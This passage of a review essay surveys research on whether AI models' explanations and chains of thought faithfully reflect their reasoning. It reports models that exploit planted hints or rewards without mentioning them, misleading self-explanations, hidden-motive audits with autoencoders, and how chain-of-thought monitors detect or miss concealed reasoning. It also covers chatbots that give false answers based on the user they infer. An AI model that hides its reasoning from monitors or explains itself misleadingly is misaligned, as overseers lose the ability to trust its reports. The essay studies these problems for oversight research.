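Explanations were less helpful in some cases than on average. NSG was 42.8% for diabetes but only 6% for moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit, where one Gemma model scored −30.4%. An explanation counted as highly misleading if all five predictors got the new case wrong after reading it, which happened in roughly 5–15% of cases, depending on the model. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let the car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that when the numbers were equal it would follow a principle of not taking active measures.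 When the researchers swapped the sexes, it contradicted that principle by swerving into the men.

Explanations written for the user predicted behaviour better than chains of thought did, at least for the Qwen models, where the researchers could read both. The chains of thought were about five times as long, so the relevant points may have been harder to find. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) found a similar difference in models that answer questions about images. In each of more than 5,000 test cases, the researchers removed one object from the image, measured how far the answer probabilities shifted, and checked whether the model's text mentioned the object. In eight models, chains of thought sometimes omitted an object whose removal shifted the probabilities a lot and mentioned one whose removal hardly shifted them. Explanations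 given after answering matched the shifts more closely.

A chain of thought apparently isn't a better guide to which features of the input mattered just because it comes before the answer and can be part of the computation. This result weakens the case for preferring it on those grounds.

### What the gain measures

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* counts an explanation as faithful if it predicts the model's behavior well. By that definition, "income exceeded debt by enough" would be a faithful explanation of the lender's enormous lookup table, even though the table only stores answers. The paper's experiment is good evidence of output faithfulness, but it doesn't show that explanations describe the model's internal computation. Lindsey and colleagues showed that an account can predict a model's answers and still misdescribe how the model reached them.

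Mayne and colleagues do offer an argument that could connect the two. They replaced each self-explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer to the first case. If self-explanations contain knowledge that only the model has, the substitutes should help less with prediction, and they did. For the GPT-5 family, NSG was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes. Across the five families, the advantage of self-explanations ranged from 1.7 to 4.3 points. They conclude that models have some privileged access to the criteria behind their own decisions.

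But the substitutes achieved between 88% and 95% of the gain, although the models that wrote them knew nothing about the internals of the model they replaced. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from what any competent model would write to defend the answer. This fits the FAX experiments, where a language model with no access to the classifier could guess its behaviour from general knowledge.

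Part of the gain may also come from correcting the predictors' tendency to guess too often that the model would change its answer. Without an explanation, one predictor made this mistake in 35% of the cases where the model kept its answer, and the explanation reduced that to 18%. This correction is useful, but a text could produce it without revealing much about the particular model.

Introspection could explain the few points of real advantage that remain, but so could training. Training that leads a model to give great weight to a patient's age may also lead it to write about age. The text would then predict the behaviour even though the model wrote it without using information about its own decision process.

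The predictors were also language models, and the stronger ones gained only about 5 percentage points, compared with 11 or 12 for the weaker ones. We can't infer from the experiment how much a doctor or a loan applicant would gain.

### Why both results can hold

Planted-hint experiments are usually cited as evidence against internal faithfulness, but they observe only outputs. Researchers ask the model the same question with and without the hint and see the answer change. An explanation that presents a derivation and omits the professor in the hint implies that the model would have given the same answer without him, which is a false prediction about a related input. So the two kinds of experiment differ less in what they show about models than in which related inputs they test.

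Suppose a chatbot follows the rule in its explanations unless the user suggests a different answer, which it then adopts. If such suggestions appear in 4 of every 100 questions, its explanations predict 96 answers correctly. A study that samples ordinary questions will correctly rate the explanations excellent, and a study that plants a suggestion in every question will correctly rate them useless. The pairs of cases in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* differ in facts such as age or cholesterol and contain no planted suggestions, so GPT-5.2's 34.7% is not evidence that its explanations are reliable when a user suggests an answer. Similarly, a doctor can't use Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 25% to judge whether the model's remarks on cholesterol are reliable.

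*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that failing to mention a hint isn't the same as being unfaithful, because equating the two assumes that a model's computation can be translated cleanly into a step-by-step account. This objection would further weaken the evidence from the hint experiments. It is fair when an influence slightly alters many parts of the computation at once, but less convincing when one sentence in the prompt reverses the answer. A model can report that in a few words, and the best model in Young's study did so about nine times in ten.

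Mayne and colleagues object that planted hints are becoming less useful as a test because capable models are misled by them less often. They quote Anthropic's statement, in its documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, that it had no viable dedicated evaluations for the faithfulness of reasoning. Young's results suggest that the decline in susceptibility has been uneven. The hints changed between 20% and 45% of answers, depending on the model, and the most susceptible model, Qwen3.5-27B, answered 85% of the questions correctly without them. These were open-weight models and the hints were blunt, so the objection may still hold for the strongest proprietary systems.

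A user who included her own guess in a question can delete it and ask again to see whether it influenced the chatbot's answer. This is a better test than reading anything the chatbot writes about itself, but she can't use it for influences she doesn't know about, such as an answer planted in a web page the chatbot has read. Requiring only that self-explanations be actionable doesn't help her with those influences either, unless she can check the chatbot's argument without knowing where it came from.

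### Monitoring an unfaithful text

Overseers who read a chain of thought to catch bad behaviour need monitorability, which is how well someone can detect the behaviour from the text. In 2025 Baker and colleagues distinguished this from the stricter demand that the text mirror the computation, and argued that an unfaithful chain of thought may still be highly informative. Meek and colleagues added that a text can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor if it omits key factors. Young summarises both papers.

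The most detailed defence of monitoring is METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, treats the chain of thought as a scratchpad. A model can do only a limited amount of computation for each word or part of a word it produces, so if a task needs more, it has to write down intermediate results. Planning sabotage probably needs more, so a model that does it is likely to leave traces in the text. A model doesn't need to write anything down to use a hint that names the answer outright, so there was little reason to expect it to mention the hint.

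To test this, METR gave models math problems that were too hard for them, along with clues to the answers. Some clues were trivial, and others took several steps to use. In one, the model had to solve a riddle in a fake email thread and add 4. The answers were whole numbers instead of multiple-choice options, so a lucky guess was very unlikely. Of the 21,272 runs with clues that the models couldn't use without writing out their reasoning, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue.

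This is a looser standard than Young's. For the clue "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", METR would accept a chain of thought in which the model claims it was told in a dream to multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 itself. The dream is made up, but the chain of thought shows all the arithmetic. When METR used a standard that required the model to mention the clue, the model often failed to mention even difficult clues.

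METR also built a detector, a language model that was given the problem and the chain of thought, but not the clue, and classified whether the model being tested had used a clue. It correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and 96.2% of those that didn't. Even for trivial clues, it identified about 99% of the runs that used them, although the models often failed to mention them.

Those rates would be less impressive if the bad behaviour were rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 runs involve sabotage and the detector works equally well on it. It would catch 99 of them but also flag about 3,800 runs without sabotage, so fewer than 3% of its alarms would be correct. That might be acceptable for a first filter if someone has time to check the alarms.

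Misleading explanations may also be unusually easy to detect in hard mathematics, because an answer without a derivation looks suspicious whatever the model writes about its source. A model can write a plausible medical argument for either of two diagnoses, so a diagnosis that depends on the patient's race may have no such gap. METR's reasoning offers little reassurance about such cases, since a simple bias can affect an answer without being worked through in the scratchpad. Chen and colleagues found similar omissions when training rewarded models for exploiting hints. The models learned to exploit the hints but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

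*CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), by Barez and colleagues, criticizes treating a chain of thought as an explanation. They estimate that almost a quarter of recent papers that build chains of thought into a model or dataset also present them as a way to make the model interpretable. Among the medical papers in their sample, 16 of 42 did. Much of this criticism is compatible with METR's results. METR's detector looks for signs of what happened in the text, whether or not the text is true. A doctor who takes the text as the reason for a diagnosis is trusting it to be true, and METR also warns against taking it at face value.

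The two sides disagree more seriously about how much safety can depend on reading a model's reasoning for evidence of what it did. METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B with a somewhat unnatural prompt that made them use the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time. The results held up under modest attempts to make the models disguise their reasoning. But a model with its own reason to hide something might try harder, and later models may differ. OpenAI has since reported that monitorability fell in GPT-6 Astra, its 2026 flagship.

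METR's argument gives one reason to expect such a decline, whatever caused it in Astra's case. As models become able to do more in a single pass, they need to write down less of their reasoning, and fewer kinds of misbehaviour will require written reasoning. Developers therefore can't assume that a detection rate measured on one model holds for its successor. They would have to measure it again, on tasks hard enough that the new model still needs to write out its reasoning.

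## Dashboards that show and change what a chatbot assumes about its user

A chatbot's reply can depend on who the model assumes the user is, and someone who reads only the reply can't easily tell. In *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues report that current models, including Claude Sonnet 5, behave differently when the user seems to be a well-known AI researcher or to work for certain AI organisations. For example, the models can become less suspicious of potentially harmful requests.

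*The System Model and the User Model* (Viégas and Wattenberg, 2023) proposes giving chatbots instruments, like a car's fuel gauge or an oven's thermometer. A display beside the conversation would show the state of the chatbot's "User Model", its internal representation of the person it is talking to, and its "System Model", its representation of itself, such as whether it is writing fiction or fact. For example, a 53-year-old in London who asks for advice on clothes would want to know if the chatbot assumes they are a teenager in Cleveland.

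Viégas and Wattenberg give an example from Portuguese, in which a speaker often has to choose a gender for the person addressed. ChatGPT addressed one user in the masculine, even while advising her on formal clothes, and switched to the feminine when she mentioned a dress. They suspect that the model makes the same inference in English, where the grammar doesn't reveal it.

Their essay was openly speculative. They had run no user studies and had no specific evidence of a User Model in any large system. The proposal relied on what they called a controversial hypothesis, that networks contain interpretable models of the world. They also suggested that a weaker assumption might be enough, namely that some functions of the activations have a general effect on the system's behaviour.

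Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) restated the proposal in *Dashboards for AI*, arguing that useful transparency doesn't require full knowledge of a system's internals because a few important dimensions may be enough. On this view, a display must reflect the model's internals, but only a small part of them. A fuel gauge leaves out nearly everything about the car, but it has to accurately measure the tank that feeds the engine. An accurate reading of an unconnected spare tank wouldn't help the driver, and a dashboard could similarly show an internal value that doesn't affect the model's output. Viégas and Wattenberg respond that many of the representations researchers have found are "causal", meaning that people can use them to control a model's outputs predictably. Researchers would still have to test whether this is true of the values on a particular dashboard.

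### How TalkTuner works

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a working prototype called TalkTuner, which runs on LLaMa2Chat-13B, an openly available model from Meta. A panel to the left of the chat shows the user's inferred age group, gender, education and socioeconomic status, each with a percentage for the model's confidence. All four start as "unknown" and change as the conversation goes on.

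To train probes for these attributes, the researchers needed conversations with users whose attributes they knew. They found no suitable human data, so they used GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat to generate 13,900 conversations, with prompts that specified an attribute, such as that the user is male, and asked for a conversation that reflected it. To check the labels, they used GPT-4 to classify the users from the text. Its answers matched the assigned labels for 88% of the conversations about age, 93% for gender and 95% for socioeconomic status. It could seldom determine a user's education unless the conversation stated it.

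The researchers then added an unfinished chatbot message to the end of each conversation, such as "I think the age of this user is", and recorded the model's activations at the last word. On these they trained a reading probe for each category, for example to separate older adults from everyone else. It computes

p = σ(⟨x, θ⟩),

where x is the list of 5,120 activations at one layer, θ is a list of learned weights of the same length, and ⟨x, θ⟩ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The function σ turns the total into a number between 0 and 1, which the panel can show as a percentage. The weights also define a direction in the space of possible activations. The further a conversation's activations lie along it, the more confidently the probe classifies the user as an older adult.

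The panel also has controls. A user can "pin" the gender to male, and the chatbot then rewrites its answer. To do this, TalkTuner steers the model by replacing its activations x with

x + N·v,

where v is a direction and N is the strength of the push. The obvious choice for v would be the reading probe's own direction. But earlier research had found that the direction that reads a property best is often not the one that changes behaviour best, so Chen and colleagues trained a second set, the control probes. The training differed in only one respect. They added no sentence about the user, and took the activations from the end of the user's last message, which is where the model starts its reply.

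For each attribute, they compared the two sets on 30 questions whose answers might depend on that attribute, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. The model answered each question twice, steered towards one value the first time and the opposite value the second, such as male and then female. The steering counted as successful if GPT-4 could tell which answer went with which value, so guessing would succeed half the time. They also measured how accurately each set read the attributes of invented users it had not been trained on.

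| Attribute | Steering, control probes | Steering, reading probes | Reading, control probes | Reading, reading probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Gender | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Education | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

The control probes were better at steering every attribute and slightly worse at reading it. The differences in steering come from few questions, though. For gender, the control probes succeeded on 28 questions and the other probes on 24. The counts were 29 and 28 for socioeconomic status, and 117 and 105 over all 120 questions. The researchers also chose the layers and the strength (N = 8) by trial on other questions, apparently using the control probes, which may have given those probes an advantage.

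The reading probe outperformed the control probe by a wider margin on text by real people. Chen and colleagues ran the gender probes on comments by 3,044 Reddit users whose gender was known. The reading probe scored 0.85 and the control probe 0.70, where guessing would score 0.5.

They suggest that pushing the activations along the reading direction moves them outside the range that conversations normally produce, whereas pushing along the control direction, at a suitable strength, keeps them inside it. The replies also differed. When the researchers used the reading direction to make the chatbot treat the user as upper-class, it recommended luxury cars but kept its usual greeting. With the control direction, it opened with "Good day to you, sir/madam!"

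### What the reading and the pin are faithful to

TalkTuner's panel therefore shows a value along one direction and acts along another. This isn't a defect in itself. A heating system measures the temperature on the wall and acts on the boiler in the basement, which works because firing the boiler reliably changes the thermometer reading. But someone has to establish that acting along one direction reliably changes the value shown along the other.

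TalkTuner adds a sentence about the user's age and takes its reading from the activations that the model computes as a result. That sentence is absent when the model recommends a restaurant, so the percentage describes the model's state when it is prompted to name the user's age, which may differ from its state while it writes the recommendation. The probes also learned to predict the labels assigned to invented users, rather than what the model assumed about them. If the panel shows the wrong age, the model may have inferred the wrong age, or the probe may have misread the model.

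Still, pushing the model's activations along the reading direction changed the answers as intended for 80% to 93% of the questions, which is good evidence that the direction overlaps with something the model uses.

The control direction has a better claim to internal faithfulness, because it comes from activations that the reply depends on and because pushing along it changes the reply. The 100% displayed beside a pin is best understood as a record of what the user asked for. Pinning adds a push of fixed size, whatever the activations were before, so it does not guarantee that the model becomes 100% confident that the user is male, which is how Chen and colleagues describe pinning. Running the reading probe again on the steered model would show how far the pin had moved the reading.

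A simpler interface would ask the chatbot what it has inferred. When Chen and colleagues asked about the user's gender, the model declined to answer in 88% of conversations, replying that it could not make such assumptions. When they made it begin its answer with "I think the gender of this user is", it was right 86% of the time, compared with 94% for the reading probe. This comparison favours the probes, which were trained on thousands of labelled examples, while the prompts included none. In one conversation they examined layer by layer, the middle layers favoured the correct gender and the last two overrode it. The results still support the internal view on one point, because a chatbot's reply can deny an inference that its activations contain.

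### No direct flights

When a user in Los Angeles asked for the best way to get to Hawaii, the chatbot at first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After Chen and colleagues set its assumption about the user's socioeconomic status to low, it said there were no direct flights. This answer gives the user false information because of her apparent class, and she would have no reason to suspect it. Merely recommending a cheaper connection to someone on a budget might have been considerate.

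The example shows that pushing the model along this direction can change its statements of fact, but not that poorer users get this answer in ordinary use. In other tests, the suggested cars and apartments became more expensive as the researchers pushed harder towards high status, so the size of the push matters, and a strength of 8 may be more than any real conversation produces. A direct test would put the Hawaii question at the end of many conversations that the panel classifies as low-status and count how often the direct flights disappear from the answer. That test would measure only outputs, but an auditor would probably not have thought to check flight times for class bias if the control hadn't turned up the example.

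### Nineteen people try the panel

Chen and colleagues gave TalkTuner to 19 people, who asked it for advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. Each person used a plain chatbot, a version with the panel, and a version with the panel and its controls. Participants were significantly more willing to use the dashboard than the plain chatbot. On a seven-point scale, their wish to see the panel in future averaged 6.11 and their wish to use the controls averaged 6.00. Five participants said, without being asked, that they preferred the controls to typing personal details into a prompt.

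Nearly half of the participants found answers they considered biased, mostly by changing a value and asking again. One man had asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, and when he set his status to low, the chatbot shortened the trip to eight days. A woman got better answers after pinning her gender to male, and said it made her sad that the settings for a better answer didn't match her profile. Trust tended to rise when the panel described people correctly, but seeing stereotyped answers often lowered it.

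These comparisons usually involve one answer before the change and one after. Unless a user asks several times with each setting, she can't tell whether the trip became two days shorter because of the pin or by chance. The study also recorded what people noticed and liked, but did not test whether the panel helped them choose better trips or clothes.

The participants were too alike for the study to show whether the panel can tell real users apart. After six turns of conversation, the panel's accuracy averaged 78% across age, gender and education. But all 19 participants had degrees, and all of them fell into the panel's "adult" category unless one of the two who were over 35 was also over 64. A panel that labeled everyone "adult" and "college" and guessed gender at random would have averaged about 83%.

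Across all turns, the panel was right more often about men (70.4%) than about women (58.6%), though with so few people the difference may be due to chance. After one woman wrote that she didn't own any dresses, the panel showed her as a man with some schooling.

The panel showed the man who had asked about the Maldives as female, although he hadn't mentioned his gender, and the chatbot kept suggesting dresses. Chen and colleagues saw this pattern several times: the reading was wrong about the user but matched how the chatbot was treating them. The panel is most useful for transparency in cases like this, because the man could see why he was getting dresses and correct the assumption. If the panel had taken his gender from an account profile, it would have been right about him but wouldn't have explained the chatbot's suggestions. Accuracy about the user is therefore a poor measure of such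 a display, although it is easier to compute than agreement with the chatbot's behaviour. The study reports that agreement only as something the researchers observed, so we don't know how often the readings failed to match the behaviour.

Five participants described the chatbot's inferences as uncomfortable, and one observed that a person with little money might dislike having to mark herself as low. Viégas and Wattenberg had anticipated this discomfort, imagining a coding assistant that correctly estimates a programmer's skill and insults him by showing him the estimate.

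### Readable information that the model may not use

The direction TalkTuner used to read the chatbot's assumptions about its user could also steer the chatbot's behaviour, though less well than the direction it used for control. Other researchers have found properties that they could read from a model's activations but could barely use to change its behaviour.

Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, gave Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, stories about people whose gains or losses of money were either settled or still only on paper. Human gamblers tend to take more risks after a paper loss and fewer after a settled one. The researchers used 756 pairs of stories to compute a direction that separated the two cases. The settled version scored higher along this direction in 91% of new pairs, and in 81% of the pairs they had reserved for testing behaviour.

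They then pushed the activations along this direction while the model chose a wager and a level of risk. The median change was zero at every strength of push. The average wager, on a scale from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs, rose by 7 to 15 francs whether they pushed towards "settled" or towards "on paper". A dashboard that displayed "losses settled" on this evidence would be right about the information in the activations, but its user would learn nothing about how the model was choosing the wager. Walsh and Barkett intervened at one layer of one model and at one position in the text, and say other layers or positions might give a different result.

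In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) examined when during training a probe can read a property from a model, and when pushing along the probe's direction changes the model's answer. Xun tested six sizes of Pythia, a family of language models with published copies saved throughout training, at eight stages each. By step 1,000 of 143,000, a probe could read the target property almost perfectly in every size. Pushing along the probe's direction had no detectable effect on the answer in 43 of the 48 combinations of size and stage, and it moved the answer the wrong way in four of the other five. Xun concludes that a probe may read a property very well and still be useless for changing the answer.

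The tasks were narrow, with a fixed answer format, and none involved inferences about a user. A replication on another family of models gave results that were weak by criteria Xun had set in advance. For the two largest Pythia models, the measurement noise was greater than the largest effect found at any model size, so a small effect there could have gone unnoticed.

Directions that are good for reading are not generally bad for steering. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) compared two ways of finding a direction in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One trains a classifier, as TalkTuner does, and the other subtracts the average activations without the behaviour from the average with it. For deception and for awareness of high stakes, the classifier's direction detected best and the difference of averages steered best. For sycophancy,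 which is agreeing with a user's false belief to please them, the results were reversed. They also found that the best layer for steering could come well before the best layer for detection. A dashboard designer therefore has to test each attribute she wants to display.

If a push doesn't change the model's output, the model may still use the information, either through a backup mechanism or along a direction that the researchers didn't try.

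### Reading and writing the same vector

In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) start from the point illustrated by the man with the dresses, that what matters is who the model believes the user is, and that no outside record can supply this. They define the user model by the beliefs that shape the model's behaviour, and train a single short vector that people can read and change.

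1. After a real conversation, they ask the model multiple-choice questions about the user, such as whether her income is low, middle or high, and record the probability it gives each option. They vary the wording and the order of the options.
2. They take the model's activations h at the end of the conversation and compress them into a vector v = A·h, which has 128 numbers where h has 4,096.
3. A second copy of the model gets the question without the conversation. They add B·v to its activations.
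4. They adjust A and B, and nothing else, until the second copy's answers resemble the first copy's as closely as possible.

The second copy receives only v from the conversation, so v must contain the information needed to reproduce the model's beliefs about the user. To change a belief from male to female, the researchers subtract the average v for male users from the average v for female users and add the difference through B. This avoids TalkTuner's use of separate directions for display and control.

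On Llama-3.1-8B, such changes flipped 78% of the model's answers about the targeted attribute. Steering the uncompressed activations with the same kind of average difference flipped 21%, and a random push flipped 13%. The uncompressed activations contain at least as much information about the user, so the same belief can appear to have almost no effect when pushed in one direction and a large effect when pushed in another. This may help explain the failed pushes above. The advantage over ordinary steering was smaller for the other two models: 23 percentage points for OLMo-3-7B and 13 for Qwen3-8B.

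The flips occurred on the same sort of multiple-choice question used to train the vector, which gives the new method an advantage. They also show that the model changed its answers to questions about the user, which need not change its advice. Bajwa and Poesio found that a push can affect a model's perception and its behaviour in conflicting ways. Holmov and colleagues have some evidence about behaviour. In their examples, changing the vector changed the hero of a story and a film recommendation. In a separate experiment, changing the user's inferred intent changed how often the model refused identical requests.

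For a dashboard, the side effects may matter more than the gain in strength. Changing one attribute also flipped an average of 37% of the answers about the other twelve. Some of this may be reasonable, since anyone who learns that a person is poor might revise a guess about her schooling. But a woman who corrects her income on a panel hasn't asked the chatbot to reconsider her education or her politics. Chen and colleagues list a similar limitation of their steering, which treats the four attributes as independent. A panel could at least reread every attribute after each pin and show which others had changed.

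Holmov and colleagues also give a reason to distrust probes trained on artificial users. Probes they trained on prompts that stated the attribute outright had a macro-F1 score of 0.99 (out of 1) on similar prompts, but only 0.43 at recovering the model's beliefs from natural conversations. Probes on the new vector scored 0.67 on those conversations. Part of the drop may be because the first test measured what the user had stated and the second measured what the model believed. TalkTuner's invented conversations were less crude than one-line declarations, and its gender reading held up fairly well on Reddit. But the Reddit test compared the reading with the users' real gender, so it doesn't show how well the panel tracks what the model believes.

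Even this method, like TalkTuner's added sentence, can't fully separate a belief from the question that elicits it. A model that has to choose between low, middle and high income will pick one even in a conversation about sorting algorithms, where income would never have affected the reply. Holmov and colleagues acknowledge that the beliefs may depend on how they ask.

### What a dashboard may claim

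Suppose a panel correctly shows that a user is over 64, but changing this value has no effect on the replies. The panel is then evidence that her messages reveal her age and that the model's activations contain it, but not that the chatbot is answering her as an older adult. This is useful if she cares about privacy, as seven of the 19 participants did, because someone with access to the activations could extract her age whether or not the replies depend on it. But the panel will mislead her if she wants to know why she got a bad answer. She may waste time changing a value that makes no difference, or see that the displayed age is correct and wrongly conclude that her age had nothing to do with the answer.

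Suppose the control works but the reading is wrong. If the reading is wrong only about the user, as it was for the man who got dresses, the panel should still show it, labelled as the chatbot's assumption so that he doesn't take it for a fact from his file. If it is wrong about the model, so that the panel shows "male" while the replies suit a woman, designers should remove the reading but can keep the control. The control's label should then describe the replies, for example "answer as for a man", because "correct what the chatbot assumes about you" would imply that a mistaken assumption had been found and removed.

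A control doesn't need to display any inference about the user. *DimSteer* (2026), for example, gives writers sliders that steer a model's activations to change the style of a text. Such a control, like the slider for simpler language, needs only output faithfulness. A pin for income that also removes direct flights from the answer fails that standard, even if GPT-4 can always tell which answer was meant for the poorer user.

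Most users would probably read a stronger claim than any of these into a panel like TalkTuner's, namely that the chatbot suggests dresses to this man because it takes him for a woman. To support that claim, a developer would need to show that replies in ordinary conversations vary with the gender reading, and that pinning the reading to the opposite value removes the difference without changing other things. TalkTuner's scores for gender, 0.94 for reading and 0.93 for steering, come from separate tests on separate material, and neither measures how often the gender on the panel is the reason for the answer beside it.

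## Written descriptions of a model's internal states

TalkTuner's panel can show only the four attributes that its designers trained probes to read. If the chatbot had concluded that its user was Russian, or that it was taking a test, the panel would not show this. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that needs no list of attributes. A Natural Language Autoencoder, or NLA, takes a model's activations at one point in a text and writes a few short passages of English about them. Anthropic announced NLAs in May 2026 and has used them to audit new Claude models before release. Anyone can try them on two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, through a website that Lin and Chanin (2026) describe in *Natural Language Autoencoders*.

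An NLA reads a model's activations instead of relying on a chatbot's stated reasons, which seems to be what the internal view requires. But its training doesn't reward it for describing those activations accurately.

### From activations to English and back

An NLA consists of two language models, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives the activations h from one layer, in the place where the numbers for a word would normally go, and writes a description z. The reconstructor sees only z and tries to work out what h was. Training makes the average of

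‖h − AR(z)‖²

as small as possible, where AR(z) is the reconstructor's guess and the expression adds up the squared differences between the two lists, entry by entry. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by trial and error, as training makes a description more likely if it led to a good guess.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

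FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of h from the mean activation).

A reconstructor that ignored the description and always guessed the mean would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

These formulas don't require the description to be true, or even to be in English. In some early runs, the verbalizer's text degenerated into gibberish while the FVE kept rising, because the reconstructor could still decode it. The researchers now keep the text readable in two ways. First, before the main training, they ask Claude Opus 4.5 to read snippets of text and write what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to do the reverse. Second, a penalty during the main training discourages the verbalizer from writing differently than it did after this warm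 start. The FVE is about 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start, and the main training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

An NLA's fluent English therefore begins as one model's guess about another model's internal state. Later training changes the descriptions' content but keeps their style, which readers may mistake for a sign that the NLA has direct access to that state.

Like gibberish, ordinary-looking sentences could be a private code that carries hidden signals. To check for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so they found little evidence of hidden signals. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) instead replaces the reconstructor with one that did not train alongside the verbalizer. It calls wording that works only with the original reconstructor a "co-adapted private code".

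### Rabbits, rewards and Russian

The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model finished the second line with "rabbit". The NLA's description of the activations at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. To find out whether this reflected a plan, the researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor, took the difference Δ between the two results, and steered the model with it:

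h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength of the push. With a strong enough push, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the other lines were odd, such as one that ended "a mouse in a house of a cat".

This is a fairly weak intervention test, although its result appears in the model's own output. A stricter version, which replaced the activations entirely with those reconstructed from the edited description, had no effect on Opus 4.6, though it worked on Claude Haiku 3.5 at a layer where earlier research had located the planning. The edited text also contained the word "mouse", so the push might simply have made that word more likely, regardless of what the model had been planning.

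A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers edited the description to say that even numbers were penalised instead of rewarded, and steered the model with the difference between the two versions. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after random steering, although the edit had not mentioned odd numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured the model's belief about its situation. Šekrst and Geld more cautiously suggest that the steering worked much as a sentence in the prompt would have, by supplying the information that even numbers are penalised. On this interpretation, the state affects the choice, but it could be a belief, a representation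 of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain output. The behaviour is also fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

The most convincing case involved no steering. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one conversation that ended in Russian, the descriptions referred to Russian before the user had mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five such conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language the model was about to use and hardly ever mentioned another foreign language. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an untranslated reply. They searched the training data and found such examples.

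The data was faulty regardless of how the researchers found it. A tool that suggests where to look can therefore be useful even if many of its sentences are false, as long as someone checks what it points to.

### Invented details

Many sentences in these descriptions are false. For instance, the description of the couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model check the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims against the texts it described. Claims about a text's general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. False claims were usually related to the text's subject. For example, a description of a passage on Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. A claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words.

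The researchers also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more on average than deleting false ones, but the pattern was too noisy to show which claims in a particular description were true.

In their models, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as training continued. However, Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, reports that under the standard training recipe, the descriptions became more useful for predicting the model's behaviour but also contained more unsupported details. Chen proposes training the verbalizer on the whole range of activations that fit a description, instead of on a single reconstruction, and reports that this slows the growth of unsupported details while keeping the gain in usefulness.

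These checks are possible because anyone can compare a claim about a text with the text. A claim that the model was planning, suspecting or hiding something can't be checked this way, and nobody knows whether an NLA invents such claims more or less often than claims about a text.

### Finding a planted motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether NLAs help auditors, using the model described earlier that puts chocolate in its recipes because of what it believes about biased reward models. The auditor, itself a language model, could talk to this model and use various tools, and it succeeded if it identified the underlying motive. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors with an NLA succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without seeing the training data that had implanted the motive. Without an NLA, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other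 tools for reading the model's internals.

That is at least a fourfold improvement, but an auditor with an NLA still failed in more than five out of six attempts. The NLA didn't help auditors find significantly more of the odd habits. It also didn't help those who could search the right part of the training data, because a search for "reward model" led them almost directly to the answer. The choice of layer also mattered. Descriptions from a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned biased reward models, but those from a layer two-thirds of the way through did not. The researchers chose the earlier layer because previous work had found the concept there, but an auditor who doesn't know what to look for can't choose a layer that way.

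It is also unclear where the winning sentences came from. The verbalizer started as a copy of the misaligned model, so it already contained that model's information about reward models, including a fictional Oxford study of their biases. When a description named the study, the verbalizer may have drawn on the activations or on this stored information. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) cites work by Li and colleagues which found that models trained to describe activations often report their own knowledge instead of that of the model they describe. The difference between the layers suggests that the activations did matter in this experiment, since stored information alone would presumably have produced the same mentions at both. The motive was real either way, so the source of the sentences doesn't matter to the auditor, only to someone who wants to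 know what the model was computing when it added the chocolate.

### Picking out a state without explaining it

In an objection published in October 2026, Šekrst and Geld argue that a good reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to pick out a state, not that it is right about what the state does. In their example, an NLA describes a state as becoming active at apologetic words, such as "unfortunately" or "sorry", and adds that the model is choosing to soften bad news.

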